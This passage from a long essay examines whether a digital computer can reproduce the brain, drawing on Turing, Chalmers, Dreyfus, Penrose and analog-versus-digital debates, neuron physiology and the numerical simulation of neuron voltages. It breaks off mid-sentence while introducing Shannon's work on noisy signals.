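Turing (1951) made the same argument fourteen years before Dreyfus, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC Radio lecture broadcast that May. He argued that digital computers are universal in the sense that, although they cannot replace a bulldozer, they can replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. If brains are machines of this general kind, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain.

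Turing stated that his argument assumed the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. The computer also needed enough speed, which existing machines might already have, and enough storage, which he guessed would require a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester. Somebody also had to write the program. He compared this problem to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to put on it. He considered people's ignorance of how to write the program the best reason for objecting to the phrase "electronic brain". He was inclined to think that people would find the program, and that by the end of the century it might be very hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's, but he presented this as an opinion rather than a conclusion of his argument.

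The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the reply into a forecast. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

He concluded that such artificial intelligence will exist before long (within centuries), unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from using the capacity to emulate the brain. He defined a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

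The argument depends most on the second of these premises, because it combines the claims that mathematics can describe the brain, that a computer can calculate the description and that people will have the means to do it. Chalmers supported it partly by saying that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. He based the claim that people will be able to do it on the steady growth of knowledge about biological machines, and saw no sign of a limit to that growth. This is an extrapolation, but a fairly modest one if it has centuries to come true. Dreyfus based his contrary claim on what people knew and could compute in 1965, and he gave no reason to think that either would stay the same.

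Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level artificial intelligence within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not building faster hardware. This obstacle would not hold up a brain emulation in the same way, because its makers would copy the brain's algorithms without having to discover them.

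Chalmers also replied to Dreyfus, whom he described as arguing that no computational machine could ever emulate human cognitive activity, a stronger claim than Dreyfus had made in 1965. Chalmers answered that Dreyfus's objections concern machines that manipulate symbols by rules, while the brain may be a different kind of mechanical system, such as a neural network, which people could build. He added that an artificial intelligence need not be a computer at all. His reply supports the conclusion that an artefact could be intelligent, which Dreyfus did not dispute. It counts against Dreyfus's view of digital computers only because a digital computer can run a neural network.

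Some leading artificial intelligence researchers still use the reply, usually in a much shorter form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, received an honorary degree from the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). In his speech he said "The brain is a biological computer", and asked why a digital computer should not be able to do the same things. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he then said that AI would do everything people can do, perhaps in three, five or ten years, though he stressed that the timing was uncertain.

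Sutskever's argument depends on what "computer" means. If it means any physical thing that processes information, then the brain is a computer, but Sutskever still has to show that a digital computer can reproduce what the brain does. If it means a digital computer, then the argument assumes that the brain is one, which Dreyfus denied. Under either meaning, the argument doesn't support a timeline of three to ten years, which would require evidence about the progress of research.

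In the published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the human brain "the only existence proof" known so far that general intelligence is possible. But he regards whether enlarging present models will be enough to match the brain as an open empirical question, and would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed.

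The reply assumes that people have general intelligence, and Hassabis also explained what "general" means here. He meant that people can learn an enormous range of things, which is all the reply requires. Brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could also invent science and build jets. People are still bad at many things, such as multiplying long numbers in their heads. This is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method does better than every other on all possible problems.

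Hassabis's remark that the brain is roughly a biological Turing machine is less useful for the reply. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, with unlimited time and memory, that Turing used to define what any program can compute. Hassabis inferred that a brain could in theory learn anything computable. This is plausible, since a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand. But the reply depends on the reverse claim, that a computer can do anything a brain can do, and people's ability to follow programs does not establish this.

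### From an existing brain to a new design

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the comparison with flight to argue that the existence of intelligent animals should give people great confidence of matching them "in short order". Birds showed that flight was possible but not how to build a flying machine, so Moravec needed some other reason to expect quick success.

Chalmers tries to supply one in his second argument, which is based on evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to do the same, and much faster. The argument requires that intelligence was not too hard to find, but it does not require anyone to understand or simulate the brain. Chalmers acknowledges that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck.

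Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how much luck evolution might have needed to produce intelligence, and found the evidence difficult to interpret. They compared the possibility that intelligence evolves easily, and so develops on most planets that have life, with the possibility that it develops on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In both cases, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence did develop. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would therefore learn nothing about which is true from finding that their own ancestors evolved intelligence. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

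Whether this reasoning is right depends on an unsettled question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrated with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them finds that their room is among the first ten and asks how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers of their kind. A room number of ten or lower is certain after heads and has a probability of 1 in 100 after tails. The chance of heads is therefore

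$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also take their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before the person looks at the room number, because it produces a hundred times as many people. Seeing a low number favours heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

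With the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that people evolved on Earth does not favour either the easy or the hard evolution of intelligence. If the Self-Indication Assumption is added, the same fact favours easy evolution by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, since that many times more planets would have observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom noted that almost no evidence from biology could outweigh such a factor, and that some people will distrust a method that settles an empirical question with almost no observation of the world.

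Those who reject the Self-Indication Assumption need evidence that the selection effect does not distort. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants are also clever, and their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. The selection effect guarantees that each necessary step happened once, among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. So the path from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow is probably not extremely hard. The evidence does not cover the origin of neurons, which all these animals share, or the development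 from crow-level to human abilities, which no other living species has completed.

The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the rare people who succeed, the three hard locks take about the same time on average, 0.2 or 0.3 hours each, and about as much time is left over at the end. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, out of a total of about 5.5 billion. If this leftover time is typical of the gap between hard steps in the evolution of intelligence, there cannot have been many of them. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven, only 21 percent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth. The model also implies that there was very probably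 at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. They also found two other gaps. First, even if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, inferring that it will not be very hard for engineers requires some independent confidence in their abilities. Second, if engineers planned to rerun evolution on a computer, simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest computer of the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could leave out much of what evolution did, but nobody knew how much.

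The selection effect does not weaken the emulation argument. Even if human brains are the result of an extremely improbable accident, they exist, and someone who copies a brain does not have to repeat the accident. The two arguments therefore face different difficulties, since emulation requires a very detailed copy of a brain, whereas designing something new might be very hard. Neither difficulty casts doubt on the claim that an intelligent artefact is possible.

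### Bodies, souls and uncomputable physics

Other critics reject the premise that the brain produces intelligence, which Dreyfus accepted, at least in 1965. His own footnote raises a doubt about it, since a brain may produce intelligence only as part of a body that acts in the world. A defender of the reply can answer that bodies and their surroundings are physical too, so programmers could simulate them along with the brain, or connect the simulated brain to a robot. This would make the project more expensive, but it would not add anything that a computer cannot calculate.

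Dualists deny that the mind is wholly physical, but only some of them have to reject the reply. A dualist might hold that conscious experience is distinct from the brain's activity and has no effect on it. A perfect simulation of the brain would then behave just like the original, whether or not it was conscious. To reject the reply, a dualist has to say that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does, as Descartes believed. Some neurons would then fire when physical causes alone would not have made them fire.

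Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this stronger kind. He added that even a nonphysical influence might follow a pattern that people could emulate, or might arise again in an artificial brain. But he did not consider the matter entirely settled while so little was known about the brain and consciousness. The reply therefore depends on a claim about the brain that is well supported but not proven.

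A different objection accepts that the brain is physical but denies that anyone can calculate what it will do. Turing mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had argued that quantum mechanics makes this impossible even in theory, because it gives only probabilities for some events. But a simulation only has to behave in one of the ways a person might have behaved, not predict exactly what that person will do. A computer can choose among these possible behaviors at random with the right probabilities. In the same lecture Turing suggested attaching a roulette wheel or a supply of radium to a machine, although he was discussing how to make it appear to have free will.

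Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, has a more radical objection. He holds that the brain depends on uncomputable physical processes, which no program could calculate correctly however long it ran. Some mathematical problems are uncomputable. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop. If the brain depended on an uncomputable physical process, a digital computer could not reproduce that process, and the fifth premise would be false.

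One motive for this view is a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that nobody can prove by those rules. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that the statement is true, and so must be more than machines. But they can see this only if they know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. A simulated mathematician could also make mistakes, as real ones do, even if the computer did all the underlying arithmetic correctly.

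Quantum mechanics as physicists now use it does not support Penrose's argument either, so the argument depends on a new kind of physics that nobody has yet found. A digital computer can calculate the probabilities in quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, though the work may grow very quickly with the number of particles. To describe 50 particles with two states each, a program may need 2<sup>50</sup> numbers, or about a thousand trillion, and each further particle doubles the total. If thinking depended on ordinary quantum effects, simulating a brain might be impractical, but it would still be possible in principle.

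Hassabis conceded too much on this point in a podcast interview. According to the transcript in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, he said that if the brain has quantum effects, as Penrose believes, then classical (ordinary digital) machines will never have them. He also said that nobody has yet found anything uncomputable in the universe, and he called his own view, that computers might be able to model everything in it, a guess. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any finite list of measurements agrees with some program, so measurements alone could never reveal an uncomputable process. Physicists could recognise one only through a well-tested theory that implied it, and they have no such theory of the brain.

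Chalmers replied to Penrose that if brains use special quantum processes, people could build artificial systems that use them too. This again defends the possibility of an intelligent artefact, but not of an intelligent digital computer. If Penrose were right, Dreyfus would also be right that digital computers must fall short of the brain, but not for any reason he gave in 1965, when he accepted that they could in principle calculate any physical process.

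## Whether the brain is analog or digital

Many people who expected digital computers to think believed that the brain was itself a digital computer. This idea owed much to a 1943 theory by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They assumed that a nerve cell, or neuron, either fires or does not, and that time passes in equal steps, with neurons firing only at those steps. A network of such cells is a digital machine. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch called the nervous system "par excellence a logical machine", and by "logical" he meant digital. He made an exception for sense organs such as the eye, which signals the intensity of light, a continuous quantity, by how often it sends impulses.

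### Dreyfus's biological argument

Nerve impulses are all-or-none, so a stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger impulse. Dreyfus accepted this in 1972 but denied that it makes the brain digital. The clicks of a Geiger counter are also all-or-none, but their rate indicates the level of radiation. By Dreyfus's definition, the brain would be digital only if each impulse corresponded to a step in information processing. If the smallest meaningful unit is the rate of firing, the brain works as an analog device.

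The reasoning is sound, but it leaves open whether the rate does carry the information. Dreyfus relied on four scientists for that claim. The most famous was John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to invent the modern digital computer. Dreyfus quoted two passages from von Neumann as if one continued the other, but they come from different works, written years apart, in which von Neumann located the analog part of the brain in different places. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in September 1948, he compared the nerve impulse to a binary digit and located the analog part in the chemistry of the blood and other fluids. By the time of *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), he thought that the impulses themselves carried meaning partly in an analog way, for instance by how closely they followed one another, though he called the evidence "scanty and inadequate".

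In both works von Neumann described the brain as a mixture of analog and digital. Using his own definition, Dreyfus nevertheless wrote that von Neumann could be understood as suggesting that the brain functions "exclusively like an analogue computer". This goes well beyond what von Neumann wrote. In his last book, *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), he still granted the nervous system "a prima facie digital character", a phrase quoted in *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015). Later in the book he argued that what matters in a train of impulses is its frequency and other statistical features, not the exact position of each impulse. He had moved towards Dreyfus's view of the code without concluding that everything in the brain is analog.

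The zoologist Theodore Bullock supplied the most detailed evidence. In 1958 he reported that, in the higher invertebrates, incoming signals add up inside a neuron in a graded way before it fires, and that they count for more or less depending on the pathway. He concluded that biologists could no longer think of the typical synapse, the junction between two neurons, as exclusively digital, and that it was more like a complex analog device. This is good evidence against the view that neurons are switches. But the neuron Bullock described still ends by firing an impulse, so his findings don't show that the brain is only analog.

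Jerome Lettvin of MIT suggested in a 1969 lecture that the branches of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's impulses, might act as filters. Each branch would block impulses above a frequency that depends on its thickness, so one neuron could send different signals to different places. Dreyfus inferred that if such effects are crucial, there is no reason to hope that any formalism can describe how neurons process information. This does not follow, because engineers describe filters with simple equations. The inference is also hard to reconcile with his concession, a few pages later in the same book, that all the continuous physical and chemical processes involved can in principle be formalized.

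Last, Dreyfus cited Walter Rosenblith, also of MIT, who wrote in 1966 that the all-or-none law no longer justified treating relays as adequate models of neurons. A sequence of impulses may reflect the activity of thousands of other neurons in a finely graded way. Rosenblith expected detailed comparisons between brains and computers to be "frustrating and inconclusive". Dreyfus quoted this and then drew a conclusion from such a comparison. He wrote that the parts of a brain interact strongly and the parts of a computer do not, and that the biological evidence, as far as it is relevant, therefore counts against the possibility of intelligent digital computers. But a computer can calculate a strong interaction without its own parts interacting strongly. In the resistor circuit that finds the shortest road, changing one resistance changes the voltage at both junctions, and a program that solves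 the two equations calculates both changes correctly.

### How a neuron works

The inside of a typical neuron at rest is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Signals from other neurons arrive mostly on its dendrites, the branching extensions of the cell. Each signal raises or lowers the voltage a little, and the change fades. If the voltage near the start of the axon reaches a threshold, often around 15 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires.

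With invented but realistic numbers, suppose that each signal adds 6 millivolts, and that this contribution shrinks to 37 percent of its size every 10 milliseconds. If three signals arrive 5 milliseconds apart, the total just after the third is

$$6 + 6e^{-0.5} + 6e^{-1} \approx 11.8$$

The neuron stays silent. If the same three signals arrive 1 millisecond apart, the total is

$$6 + 6e^{-0.1} + 6e^{-0.2} \approx 16.3$$

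and the neuron fires. Up to this point everything has varied continuously, including the times at which the signals arrive.

When a neuron fires, channels in its cell membrane open, charged sodium atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a millisecond or two. Neurophysiologists call this a spike. Its size hardly depends on the strength of the input, and the axon regenerates it along the way, so it reaches the far end undiminished.

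When the spike reaches the end of the axon, it lets in calcium, and the axon may release a chemical transmitter onto the next neuron. In 1954, working on frog muscle, José del Castillo and Bernard Katz found that the transmitter comes in packets. The muscle's responses were whole multiples of a smallest response, as if the nerve had released one packet, or two, or three. Chance affects the number released, and at many synapses in the brain a spike often releases none. Packets that arrive change the next neuron's voltage by a graded amount. That change starts to fade, and the process begins again.

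A neuron thus alternates between continuous and discrete processes. It sums signals continuously, but it fires discrete spikes and releases neurotransmitter in discrete packets. The timing of the spikes is continuous. Neurons have no common clock, so a spike can occur at any time, not only at fixed steps as McCulloch and Pitts assumed.

### What carries the information

Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman showed in 1926 that some neurons signal by how fast they fire. They hung weights on a frog's muscle and recorded from a single receptor that responds to stretching. The receptor fired faster when the weight was heavier. Neuroscientists have argued since then about how much information firing rates carry, and whether the exact timing of spikes matters too.

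How much information a neuron's spikes can carry depends on whether their timing matters or only their number. Suppose a neuron fires five times in 100 milliseconds. If only the number matters, the message is "five". If the millisecond in which each spike falls also matters, the five spikes can be arranged in about 75 million ways, ignoring the short pause a neuron needs after each one.

Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski found in 1995 that neurons fire precisely enough for the timing of their spikes to carry information. They repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Spike times varied between trials when the current was constant, but repeated to within a millisecond when it fluctuated like natural input. In 2004 Roland Johansson and Ingvars Birznieks recorded from people's touch fibres while a device pressed on their fingertips. The order in which different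 fibres fired their first spikes revealed the direction of the force and the shape of the surface sooner than firing rates could, because measuring a rate takes at least two spikes.

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth, Beeren and colleagues (2010) came to the opposite view about the part of the rat's cortex that serves its whiskers. They made one neuron fire a single extra spike and estimated that this caused about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Because stray spikes are common and each one must disturb the exact pattern of firing around it, the researchers concluded that the cortex has to rely mainly on firing rates. This does not conflict with the fingertip result, since the fibres there respond directly to a sudden event outside the body, and different parts of the nervous system probably use different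 codes.

The dispute over whether neurons encode information in their firing rate or in the intervals between spikes matters less to Dreyfus's argument than it seems to, because both are graded quantities. A spike does not stand for a 1 and its absence for a 0 in either code, since that would require fixed time steps, which neurons lack.

Research on dendrites has made the neuron look still less like a switch. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, studied tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. They found that dendrites produce spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and get weaker as the input increases. Such a dendrite could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a task that had seemed to need a network of several neurons. These spikes are hard to classify as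 digital or analog, because they have a threshold but vary in size.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured the complexity of a whole cell by training artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a rat neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed from the model one type of receptor, whose current grows sharply as the voltage rises, a single hidden layer was enough. The result concerns a model and not a living cell, but it means that the simple units of most artificial networks leave out much of what a neuron does.

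The conditions that strengthen synapses also differ between dendrites. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. On the upper dendrites, synapses grew stronger if they were active together with their neighbours. On the lower ones, they grew stronger if their activity coincided with the cell's own spikes. When the researchers stopped the cells from spiking, strengthening declined only on the lower dendrites. Events in a neuron other than its spikes can therefore have lasting effects.

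Axons carry smaller voltage changes as well as spikes. In 2006 Henrik Alle and Jörg Geiger, and a separate group led by David McCormick, recorded from axons in brain slices. Both groups found that voltage changes too small to trigger a spike spread several hundred micrometres along the axon and altered how strongly the next spike affected the receiving neuron. A spike's effect can therefore depend on the cell's voltage beforehand.

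Small changes at the ending can matter because release depends steeply on calcium. In 1967 Frederick Dodge and Rami Rahamimoff found that release at the frog's nerve-muscle junction rises with about the fourth power of the calcium concentration, so 10 percent more calcium gives 1.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.46, times as much transmitter. Graded voltages, however, act only locally. If a voltage shrinks to 37 percent of its size every 0.4 millimetres, less than 1 percent is left after 2 millimetres, whereas a spike can cross the whole brain. In the retina, where distances are tiny, the light-sensitive cells signal by graded voltages alone.

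Dreyfus was right to reject the model of the brain as a set of on/off switches, and the evidence against that model is much stronger now than it was in 1972. His claim that the brain is exclusively analog has held up less well, because long-distance communication in the brain depends on all-or-none spikes. Von Neumann's description of the brain as "mixed" is more accurate.

### Definitions of analog and digital

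Some of the disagreement is about words, because philosophers have defined "analog" and "digital" in several ways. A single neuron shows how the definitions differ. Suppose that one of Adrian and Zotterman's stretch receptors fires about 40 times a second under a light weight and 60 times under a heavier one, and that the spinal cord responds to the rate. The receptor is analog by Dreyfus's definition, because no single spike stands for anything.

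On 15 November 1973, The New York Review of Books published a review of Dreyfus's book that explained the distinction between analog and digital devices more clearly than he had. According to the review, both kinds of device pass through intermediate positions, but these positions represent something only in an analog device. A voltage halfway up a spike represents nothing, while a rate of 50 spikes a second represents an intermediate weight, so the receptor is analog with respect to its firing rate.

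In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called a system of symbols analog if it is dense, meaning that between any two symbols there is always a third. In a digital system the symbols are separate, and one can tell which one is present. A receptor that signals to the spinal cord by its firing rate is analog if any rate can count as a symbol. The same receptor is digital if the spinal cord in effect counts the spikes in each tenth of a second, because it then receives a four or a five with nothing in between. To apply Goodman's definition, one therefore has to know how the receiving cells read the signal.

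David Lewis objected in *Analog and Digital* (1971) that some analog devices move in steps. An electrical dial may click from one resistance to the next and still represent a number by the size of the resistance. Lewis therefore called a representation analog if it uses a physical magnitude that is basic, or nearly basic, in the language of physics. A digital representation uses separate digits to represent a number, as "47" does. A receptor's firing rate is a number of events per second, which is probably close enough to basic for the receptor to count as analog.

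In *Analog and Analog* (1981), John Haugeland looked instead at how reliably people or devices can write and read the symbols. Writing is digital because a person can copy a word perfectly, letter by letter, whereas a person cutting a board to a certain length can only come close. The receptor does not fire in quite the same way each time the same weight pulls on it, so its signal conveys the weight to the spinal cord only approximately and is analog by Haugeland's definition. If all that mattered was whether the receptor fired, the signal could get through perfectly and would be digital.

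Corey Maley developed Lewis's view in *Analog and digital, continuous and discrete* (2011). He holds that a representation is analog if it grows as the thing it represents grows, whether smoothly or in steps. A clock whose second hand ticks is still an analog clock. On this view the receptor is analog even if the spinal cord counts whole spikes. McCulloch's example of a digital device was a jug into which a farmer drops a pebble for each sheaf of grain. Maley could agree with McCulloch on every fact about the jug and still call it analog, because more pebbles mean more sheaves. By his definition, only a written number such as "12" would be digital.

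Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar reject both labels in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013). They argue that neural signals are not digital, because spikes do not form strings of digits and usually matter for their rate or timing. They also argue that the signals are not analog, because an analog computer works on continuous variables and spikes are discrete events. They conclude that neural computation is its own kind of computation. Maley could answer that an analog signal need not be continuous, in which case the disagreement is largely about the meaning of "analog".

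| Definition | What decides the matter | Verdict on the receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Whether there is always another symbol between any two | Analog, or digital if the receiving cell counts spikes in fixed periods |
| Lewis | Whether a basic physical magnitude represents the number | Probably analog |
| Haugeland | Whether reading and writing can be perfect or only approximate | Analog |
| Maley | Whether the signal grows with what it represents | Analog |
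| Piccinini and Bahar | Whether the signal is continuous, a string of digits, or something else | Neither |

If the receptor's firing rate can take any value, none of these definitions makes the receptor digital. But they do not settle whether the whole brain is analog or digital, because a receptor that measures one quantity is unusually simple. Nobody knows what most neurons in the cortex represent, or whether each represents anything on its own.

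### From brains to computers

In the 1960s, some arguments about the mind relied on the idea that the brain is a digital computer. In 1968, for example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote about how people judge distance from texture, such as pebbles on a beach looking smaller and denser further off. He argued that the nervous system must compute how fast the texture changes, and that each of its operations is therefore identical with some sequence of elementary operations. Dreyfus replied, as he had with the ion solution, that an analog device could measure such a change without going through any sequence, just as the planets stay in their orbits without solving differential equations.

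In 1976, Newell and Simon made the more ambitious claim that operating on symbols, as a digital computer does, is both necessary and sufficient for intelligent action. Evidence about the brain can count against only the claim that it is necessary. If people are intelligent and their brains do not operate on symbols, then operating on symbols is not necessary for intelligence, but it might still be sufficient.

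Even the first half can still be true if neurons are partly analog, because a digital process can run on parts that are not digital. Von Neumann described one way to do this in *Probabilistic Logics*. He replaced each wire in a machine with a bundle of wires, and counted the signal as a yes if at least 93 percent of them were active and as a no if at most 7 percent were. The active share can take many values, but the machine uses only two. If each component fails once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear signal about 3 percent of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 about three times in ten billion. He estimated that a nervous system would need bundles of somewhat more than 20,000 wires to run for 10,000 years between serious errors. He did not claim that the brain is built this way, but his example shows that the behaviour of single neurons is not enough to rule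 out symbols at a higher level. Dreyfus needed his other arguments, about chess players, translation and context, to reach that conclusion.

By Dreyfus's definition, a trained neural network running on an ordinary digital computer does not process information digitally either, because hardly any of the stored bits stand for a symbol. A brain that is not digital in his sense may therefore have something in common with a program on a digital computer.

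The biological evidence removes one reason to think that digital computers can be intelligent. If brains were digital computers, every intelligent person would be proof that a digital computer can be intelligent, and programmers would only have to find the right program. Brains are not digital computers in any straightforward way, so anyone who expects digital machines to match them needs another argument. Dreyfus was right about this, and it was an important point against researchers who assumed the brain was digital. He also claimed that biology counts against intelligent digital computers, but to support that he would need evidence that only a device organised like a brain can do what a brain does.

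He did not provide any, and many artificial intelligence researchers are not trying to build such a device. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers a recent book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who deny that the brain is a machine of any kind. He mentions Piccinini's broader notion of computation, under which it is one. But he mainly answers that even if the brain does not compute as a digital computer does, the goal is to create something "functionally equivalent" to it, not another brain.

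Dreyfus conceded that an analog organism might be constructed. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied that to construct one, people would have to understand how its physical structure produces its behaviour. The same structure might then produce the same behaviour in a different material, and the reviewer saw no reason in principle why a digital machine could not model it.

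## Whether a digital machine can reproduce a continuous one

Some people conclude that no digital computer could behave as a brain does, because neurons rely on continuous processes and digital computers work in steps. Turing (1950) listed this among nine objections to thinking machines and accepted its premise. He wrote that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error about the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to what the neuron sends out. He did not think this continuity mattered much. In a 1948 report that *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* quotes, he described brains as probably continuous but "very similar to much discrete machinery", and he thought they could have been truly discrete without any essential change.

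### Turing's answer to the argument from continuity

Turing answered the objection with his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He replaced the person with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser. Vannevar Bush built a famous one at MIT around 1931 to solve equations about rates of change. Its wheels rested on turning discs, and a wheel turned faster the further it sat from the centre of its disc, so its total rotation added up a continuously changing quantity. The wheels slipped a little, so the answers were slightly inaccurate.

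A digital computer could not predict exactly which answer a differential analyser would give, but Turing pointed out that it could give the right sort of answer. If the interrogator asked for the value of π, about 3.1416, the computer might choose at random with these probabilities:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

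Turing thought that the interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

A patient interrogator might still tell the two machines apart. If a worn wheel makes the analyser read high all afternoon, its answers for π and 2π will both be too large, while a computer that chooses each answer independently will make unrelated errors. The programmer could have the computer pick an amount of wear at the start and apply it to every answer, but the computer would then be simulating something inside the analyser as well as its answers. Nobody could write out a table of probabilities for everything a person might say, so anyone who wants to reproduce a brain by simulation has to calculate what happens inside it.

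### Calculating a voltage in steps

The simplest continuous process in a neuron is the change in its voltage when a steady current flows in. If *V* is the voltage above rest, *I* the current and *R* the resistance of the membrane, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{RI - V}{\tau}$$

The voltage rises towards *RI*, slowing as it gets closer. The time constant τ determines how fast it rises. If *RI* is 10 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds and the voltage starts at 0, the exact voltage after 20 milliseconds is 10(1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 6.321 millivolts.

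A digital computer can get close to this without the exact formula. At the start the voltage is rising by 10/20, or 0.5, millivolts per millisecond. The program holds this rate constant for one millisecond, which gives 0.5 millivolts. The rate is now 9.5/20, or 0.475, so the next value is 0.975, and so on for twenty steps. The result is slightly too high because the true rate falls during each step. Shorter steps reduce the error in proportion. Taking a trial half-step and using the rate in the middle of the interval reduces it much more.

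| Method | Voltage after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 6.321 mV | none |
| Steps of 1 ms | 6.415 mV | 0.094 mV |
| Steps of 0.1 ms | 6.330 mV | 0.009 mV |
| Steps of 1 ms, using the rate at the midpoint | 6.320 mV | 0.002 mV |

Real neurons do not follow the exact solution this closely. Their voltage fluctuates, partly because channels in the membrane open and close at random. In 2005 Gilad Jacobson and colleagues measured these fluctuations in slices of rat cortex. The standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, was 0.19 millivolts when the inside of the cell was 75 millivolts below the outside, and 0.54 millivolts when it was 55 millivolts below. The error from using steps of 0.1 milliseconds is about a twentieth of the smaller figure.

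An error smaller than the noise can still matter, because noise goes both ways and averages out, while this error always makes the voltage too high. It matters most near the threshold, where Turing's point about small errors applies. Suppose that the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, that the voltage would reach 14.9 without noise, and that the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The neuron then fires 42.1 percent of the time. If the simulation makes the voltage 0.009 millivolts too high, the simulated neuron fires 42.8 percent of the time. The simulation may well fire on a trial when the real neuron does not, but the real neuron's own response would also vary from trial to trial. The simulation therefore has to match the probability of firing, and the programmer can bring that as close as necessary by shortening the steps.

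In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in a squid's giant axon, one for the voltage and three for the opening and closing of the axon's channels. The Cambridge computer was out of service, so Huxley solved them one time step at a time on a hand-cranked calculator, which is a digital machine. He calculated that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Computers later solved the same equations with finer steps and got almost the same speed as Huxley, so his arithmetic was not the main cause of the difference.

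### Sampling and noise

A program that computes the voltage only every tenth of a millisecond need not lose any information about the moments in between. According to the sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequencies above *B* cycles per second, slightly more than 2*B* samples a second determine it completely, including its course between the samples. To take a different course between the same samples, the signal would have to contain frequencies above *B*. Compact discs rely on this theorem to store sound as 44,100 samples per second, which is enough for every frequency that people can hear.

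No real signal has a strict upper limit on its frequencies, but its faster components are often too weak to matter. A membrane with a time constant of 20 milliseconds reduces a fluctuation of 1,000 cycles per second to less than 1 percent of the size a very slow one would have. Spikes change faster, so they need to be sampled more often.

The samples raise a further problem, because an exact voltage could have infinitely many decimal places and a digital computer can store only some of them. Noise makes most of the decimal places worthless. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy continuous signal can carry:

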